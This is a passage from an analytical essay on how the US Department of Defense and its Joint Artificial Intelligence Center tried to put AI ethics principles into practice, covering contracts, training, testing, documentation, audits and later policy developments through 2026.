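The audience for the ethics principles included American technology companies as well as allies. "That's where all of the innovation is going on," Mulchandani said of industry in October. Project Maven, which used AI to analyze video from surveillance drones, had caused difficulty with the industry. Thousands of Google employees protested the company's involvement, and Google withdrew in 2018. It later ruled out using its AI research to create weapons, according to ITPro's *Top US general accuses Google of working to 'directly benefit' Chinese military*.

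Shanahan, who had run Maven, insisted in 2019 that it was "not a weapons project", but Breaking Defense (2019) added that Maven's analysis could find targets for other forces to strike. Shanahan thought the Pentagon had "lost the narrative" by being too closed about its aims. If he was right, having a spokesman from Silicon Valley who talked readily about ethics was part of the solution.

At a briefing in July 2020, Mulchandani said that the JAIC had "overwhelming support and interest from tech industry" and that it had contracts and work under way with all the major technology and AI companies, including Google. An analysis by the group Tech Inquiry, published the day before the briefing and cited by VentureBeat, is good evidence that companies were willing to sell. It found that firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft held thousands of contracts with the Pentagon and federal law enforcement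 agencies.

A contract signed by executives does not show that their engineers support the work, though, and the 2018 revolt came from employees. Mulchandani cited no survey of staff and did not say what Google was doing for the JAIC. A company can sell office software or cloud storage to the military and still refuse to work on targeting. The fire support assistant may have been easier to accept than Maven, since it reads text and does not pick out people or vehicles in video. But Boyd said in September that the JAIC was still working closely with Maven on the sensor program that included Agile Condor.

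### Developments since 2020

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 kept the standard of appropriate human judgment. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the military to speed up its use of AI, and his memorandum called for another update to the directive within 90 days (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). That deadline should have passed in September, but DoD does not appear to have announced a finished update by early December, which leaves the 2023 version as the latest public one.

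Congress may put some of the missing detail into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill on 10 June that would write the directive's review process into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Autonomous weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and record how they selected targets. These requirements are closer than the directive to what Mulchandani described in 2020. They still would not require a human in the loop, because a supervisor who can interrupt an attack need not approve it first. The draft also gives more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

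Senior officials now speak much less cautiously about autonomous weapons. In 2020 Mulchandani welcomed autonomy in operations but denied that the military was fielding autonomous weapons. On 23 April 2026 General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said they would be a "key and essential part of everything we do" (Defense One, *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare*, 2026). Caine was talking about the future and said the joint force was still thinking through the uses. Hegseth then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*, 2026). The command was still taking shape on 2 December, when *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described new deadlines for setting it up.

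DoD's relations with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, broke down in early 2026 after the company refused to relax its restrictions on using its tools for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. DoD labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the White House ordered federal agencies to phase out its products. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge temporarily blocked both measures. The government said it would appeal, but Defense One reported that by late April Trump was saying the company was "shaping up".

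In 2020 Mulchandani told reporters that the military was fielding no lethal autonomous weapons and did not invest in universal surveillance. If both statements were still true and the department intended to keep them true, Anthropic's limits would have restricted it very little. The department may have objected mainly to a supplier setting the terms. But the dispute shows why a company might want such limits in a contract, where a change of leadership or policy cannot quietly remove them.

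## How the JAIC said it was putting the principles into practice

On the day DoD announced the principles, Shanahan told reporters that devising them "was the easy part" and that the hard part would be understanding where to apply them. In May, Klare (2020) judged in *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* that this work had barely begun. By 10 September, according to the Department of Defense, Mulchandani was claiming "great progress" in implementing the principles in acquisition, development and testing.

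Mulchandani and his colleagues described six main measures that year. The JAIC seldom matched them to particular principles, so most of the matches below are inferences.

| Measure | Who ran it | Principles it mainly served |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics terms in contracts | JAIC policy and acquisition staff | Potentially all five |
| Ethics policy team and subcommittee | Alka Patel | All five |
| Responsible AI Champions course | Alka Patel | Responsible, traceable |
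| Product testing | Jane Pinelis | Reliable, equitable, governable |
| Model documentation | Patel's team and JAIC developers | Traceable, equitable |
| AI Executive Steering Group | Senior officials from across DoD | All five, through oversight |

### The warfighting contract

The JAIC wrote the principles into the request for proposals for its joint warfighting work. On 18 May 2020, the JAIC and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, awarded Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year, $800 million task order for that work. The tasks ranged from labeling data to building AI products and moving them into existing military systems, according to GSA (2020). Nine days after the award, Mulchandani described the ethics terms as something the JAIC was "trying out" and as one of DoD's first attempts to put such policies into practice, MeriTalk reported.

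The JAIC did not release the RFP publicly. It also declined to share the guidance it was giving contractors, according to FedScoop's *JAIC launches pilot for implementing new DOD AI ethics principles*. But it disclosed that the principles were in the statement of work, the part of a contract that describes what the contractor must do. A JAIC spokesman said the policy team would advise vendors throughout the process on where it expected them to comply.

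The statement of work matters because the principles were department policy, not law. In September 2020 Nextgov noted that laws did not yet govern all of the JAIC's work. DoD could change the principles without going to Congress, and a company would not break a statute merely by ignoring them. But a contractor has to deliver what it agreed to, so a contract can bind a company to an ethics requirement that no law imposes.

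How firmly it does so depends on the wording. If the statement of work told Booz Allen to take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", almost any contractor could show that it had taken some. If it instead required separate error rates for desert, forest and city, and a correction wherever those rates differed by more than five percentage points, a contracting officer could reject a product that failed. Outsiders cannot tell how close the JAIC came to terms that specific, though the "huge internal debate" Mulchandani mentioned suggests that it found them hard to write.

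Booz Allen (2020) said in June 2020 that the principles guided the JAIC's move into warfighting, but it did not describe any product that the principles had changed. There is better evidence that the JAIC kept writing the principles into its contracts. By June 2021, it had included them in requirements for testing services and data preparation, according to Perkins Coie's *DoD Policy Calls for “Responsible AI” in Defense Procurements of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

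### Patel's team and the champions course

In February 2020, the JAIC hired a policy team, led by Patel, to work on AI ethics. In March the team set up a department-wide subcommittee on responsible AI. Its members came from bodies such as the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and it was to carry out risk analysis to inform AI programs, according to ExecutiveGov (2020). About 50 people met monthly for the rest of the year, according to the JAIC's *The AI Ethics Journey Will Hit New Heights in 2021*. The published accounts do not identify a program that the subcommittee's analysis changed.

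The team's most important promised product was a guide to what each principle meant for every kind of AI, from office software to lethal weapons. About six months after DoD adopted the principles, the JAIC expected to distribute the guide to employees across the department within another six months, FedScoop reported. But when the JAIC looked back on 2020, it was still planning a "strategy and implementation" document, apparently the same guide or its successor.

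Patel also ran the Responsible AI Champions course. She told MeriTalk that the participants included people from human resources, acquisition, and planning and budgeting. They worked through case studies and discussed how the principles applied to their own jobs. A contracts specialist might learn to ask where a vendor's training data came from before the JAIC paid for the model. The JAIC wanted graduates of the course to be "eyes and ears on the ground" who would pass concerns upward.

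FedScoop had reported in April that the trainees would come from across the department, but all 15 worked for the JAIC. The JAIC cited "very positive feedback" from the participants as evidence of success. This shows that they liked the course, but the JAIC's accounts don't include more informative measures, such as how many concerns the participants later raised and what managers did about them. Shanahan said training the whole department on AI would take five to ten years, so 15 people was a small start.

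### Pinelis's testing team

According to JAIC (2020), Pinelis's team was responsible for testing every JAIC product, first the algorithm and then the whole system under realistic conditions. By May 2020 the team had bought a "test harness", software that runs a contractor's model on representative data and measures its accuracy. The contractor gets the results, revises the model and submits it again.

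A test harness suits the "reliable" principle well. If a model predicts which trucks will break down, testers can compare its predictions with the trucks that did. They can also compare its accuracy in hot and cold climates, which would help with the "equitable" principle. The harness is much less useful for the "responsible" principle, because testers cannot tell from accuracy scores whether an officer will use good judgment or just accept the model's output.

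The JAIC first used the harness for logistics and planned to extend it to its other work. Pinelis's team also planned to classify the settings in which systems would operate by their ethical risks, and to use that classification in design and testing. This could have made the meaning of "appropriate" more definite for each kind of system. The Defense Innovation Board had recommended a similar scheme in 2019. In its public accounts from 2020, the JAIC mentioned the plan but did not set out any categories.

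Test results informed recommendations about fielding, but someone else made the decision. In August, according to Route Fifty, Pinelis said she expected DoD not to move much beyond using AI for tedious processes until it could measure whether systems followed the principles. That would have been a serious restraint if DoD had made it a rule, but it was only her expectation, and Booz Allen's warfighting contract was already almost three months old.

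### Documentation and the shared platform

To apply the "traceable" principle, the JAIC created a "model card", a standard record documenting each trained model. It tried the card out on Project Salus, its pandemic supply forecast, and wanted to extend it to all its projects. Salus is the only named product on which the JAIC is known to have used a tool made for a particular principle.

The JAIC later adopted data cards as well, which record what a dataset contains, how people labeled it, its purpose and any known biases. An engineer who inherits a model that recognizes vehicles could learn from the card that every training image came from one desert, and know to retest the model before using it in a forest. According to the JAIC's *Enabling AI with Data Cards* (2021), it had only "recently adopted" data cards in September 2021, more than eighteen months after DoD adopted the principles.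 It had just begun to develop the process for using the cards, and its data scientists were working with publicly available data.

Patel's team hoped to build such tools, along with an analysis of possible harms, into the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's shared platform for developing AI. This was probably the JAIC's best idea for making the principles routine, because a platform can block a model's release until someone has completed its card, even if the developer has forgotten their training. The JAIC described checkpoints in general terms and did not specify whether they would block a release or only prompt the developer.

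The platform's reach was also limited. Mulchandani told reporters in September 2020 that the JAIC did not envision it as "the only system that everyone will use". A program that built its AI elsewhere would not go through the checkpoints unless DoD required them there too.

### The steering group

Of these bodies, only the AI Executive Steering Group clearly had senior members. Pinelis described it as a three-star group, the rank of a lieutenant general or vice admiral, with working groups under it on subjects such as ethics and testing. Mulchandani said that every service, every combatant command (the headquarters that direct military operations) and every major policy office had a representative. He said conversations about policy and ethics were happening there "all the time". By November 2021 the structure had an AI working group and nine subcommittees, according to *Artificial Intelligence*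 (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The group could make decisions. It had approved a definition of AI for the whole department, according to a March 2020 memorandum by the JAIC's director. Its members were also senior enough to stop a program, but they came from the organizations that owned the programs, so anyone proposing to cancel one would probably have faced its sponsor in the meeting. Mulchandani described who attended and what they discussed, but he did not give an example of the group changing or rejecting a system because of the principles.

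### What could have stopped a project

Three of the measures could have stopped a project. The government could have rejected a product that broke a specific contract term, JAIC leaders could have refused to field one that failed its tests, and the steering group could have ordered a halt. The published accounts describe no case in which any of these happened on ethical grounds. This is only weak evidence that none did, since agencies rarely publicize abandoned projects. But it means the main support for Mulchandani's claim of "great progress" is the training, advice and documentation, which could improve a project but gave no one the power to block it.

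Patel replied that "understanding has to occur across the Department before we can put out policy" if the policy was to be meaningful. Her team first wanted contracting officers and software developers to share a vocabulary. She had a good point. If an engineer thinks "traceable" means keeping the source code and an auditor thinks it means explaining each prediction, an order to make systems traceable will lead to paperwork and disagreement. Pinelis's trouble turning ethical requirements into measurements also suggests that shared understanding needs to come first.

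DoD could have set some rules without waiting, however, such as barring any office from fielding an AI system without a written statement of its intended use and a report of tests within that use. Both are already part of the "reliable" principle, and neither requires much agreement on philosophy. The case for education first would also be stronger if it had reached more people. In 2020 the JAIC trained its 15 champions and gave some ethics instruction to acquisition and product managers in an October pilot.

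Patel's account of the principles suggests that the meanings of the terms were still unsettled. In early 2021 she linked both "equitable" and "responsible" to representative data and awareness of bias, according to MeriTalk's *JAIC’s Ethical AI Lead Marks Progress on Operationalizing Principles*. That fits "equitable", but "responsible" concerns human judgment and accountability for a system, which better data does little to settle.

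### The Inspector General's audit

The DoD Inspector General published its *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data and Technology* (2020) while Mulchandani was acting director. The audit found that, as of March 2020, the JAIC had taken "few steps" to develop a governance framework for AI and was going to miss a deadline that month for a formal AI policy and governance structure. JAIC officials said they had concentrated on hiring, on their first projects and on adopting the ethical principles. They also said that until October 2019 they had lacked the authority to coordinate AI work across the department.

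The auditors credited the JAIC with adopting the principles but did not examine whether particular systems followed them. The gaps they found, however, would have made the principles hard to apply. A technical manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory called a missile project AI because it used autonomous technology and algorithms, while the project's own manager said it was an autonomy project, not AI. If the project's manager was right, the five principles did not cover the missile. The JAIC also lacked a reliable list of the department's AI projects, and without one an ethics team could miss projects it needed to check.

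Most of the JAIC's ethics measures began or developed after the auditors' March cutoff, so Mulchandani could fairly have claimed progress by September, though calling it "great" is harder to justify. The JAIC gave Congress a first inventory of AI activities in April 2021, but the inventory excluded classified work, which probably includes some of the most sensitive military uses.

### Hicks's memo and the 2022 strategy

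Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles on 26 May 2021 and added some of what the 2020 adoption notice had lacked. In her memo (Department of Defense, 2021), she ordered the armed services and other offices to send representatives, at about the rank of colonel, to a Responsible AI Working Council. The JAIC was to train them with material based on the champions course, so the pilot had some influence beyond the center. The council had 120 days to recommend how to build responsible AI into acquisition and 150 days to finish a strategy with proposed actions, timelines and, where applicable, measures of progress.

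Hicks also made the JAIC's director responsible for reporting on implementation, but she did not give the director or the council a veto over programs. Two months later, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin promised that the department would "adjust, improve, or even disable" any AI system that did not behave as intended, according to Breaking Defense's *SecDef Austin Commits US To 'Responsible AI'*. He was restating the "governable" principle, and he did not say in those remarks who would be responsible for switching a system off.

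The final strategy was due in October 2021, but Hicks did not sign it until June 2022, nearly two years after the JAIC had predicted a detailed guide within six months. It became the department's "overarching guidance" for responsible AI, according to CDAO (2022).

GAO's 2022 report helps explain why written commitments had achieved so little. It assessed nine of the department's AI strategies and plans, all older than Hicks's strategy. Six fully covered ethical values, but only one fully set out activities, milestones and performance measures, and none fully covered risk. DoD had become much better at stating its values than at planning how to check its performance against them. MeriTalk reported in 2022 that most of DoD's AI for military missions was still in development, and that GAO thought it too soon to assess how effective the overall effort was.

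### After the JAIC

By the time Hicks signed the strategy, the JAIC was being phased out. In December 2021 she had ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which combined the JAIC with three other data and technology offices and began operating on 1 February 2022. A senior JAIC official told GAO that DoD intended to close the center formally by the end of September 2022.

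The merger slowed some of the work that Mulchandani had promoted. DoD paused work on department-wide guidance for buying AI until the new office had a clearer plan, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD lacks comprehensive guidance for acquiring AI technologies, says GAO* (2023). In June 2023, three years after the Booz Allen award, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department still had no such guidance. Some offices had written their own, but GAO dismissed these as "informal and internal documents", as quoted in Mondaq's *Watchdog Says*. GAO was reviewing AI purchasing in general, not ethics terms alone, but its finding means that Mulchandani's experiment had not become a standard requirement for every buyer in the department.

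The CDAO also produced a Responsible AI Toolkit, a step-by-step process for comparing a project with the principles and improving it. This was much closer to usable guidance than anything the JAIC had published in 2020, but the CDAO called the process "voluntary". The binding documents, a directive setting out the CDAO's authority and an accompanying instruction on AI policy, were late. Hicks had wanted the directive by June 2022, but both documents were still drafts two years later, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). Officials blamed the amount of coordination required and a shortage of policy staff. The delay left other offices unsure what the CDAO was responsible for.

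In that November 2024 report, the Inspector General still described the five principles as applying to the whole department. The CDAO survived into 2026, when Hegseth gave it new reporting duties. The principles' status is less clear. The preference for speed in his January memo is hard to reconcile with the "reliable" and "governable" principles, but it did not by itself repeal them. DoD may be able to stop following the principles without repealing them, because program offices can skip a voluntary process without breaking any rules.
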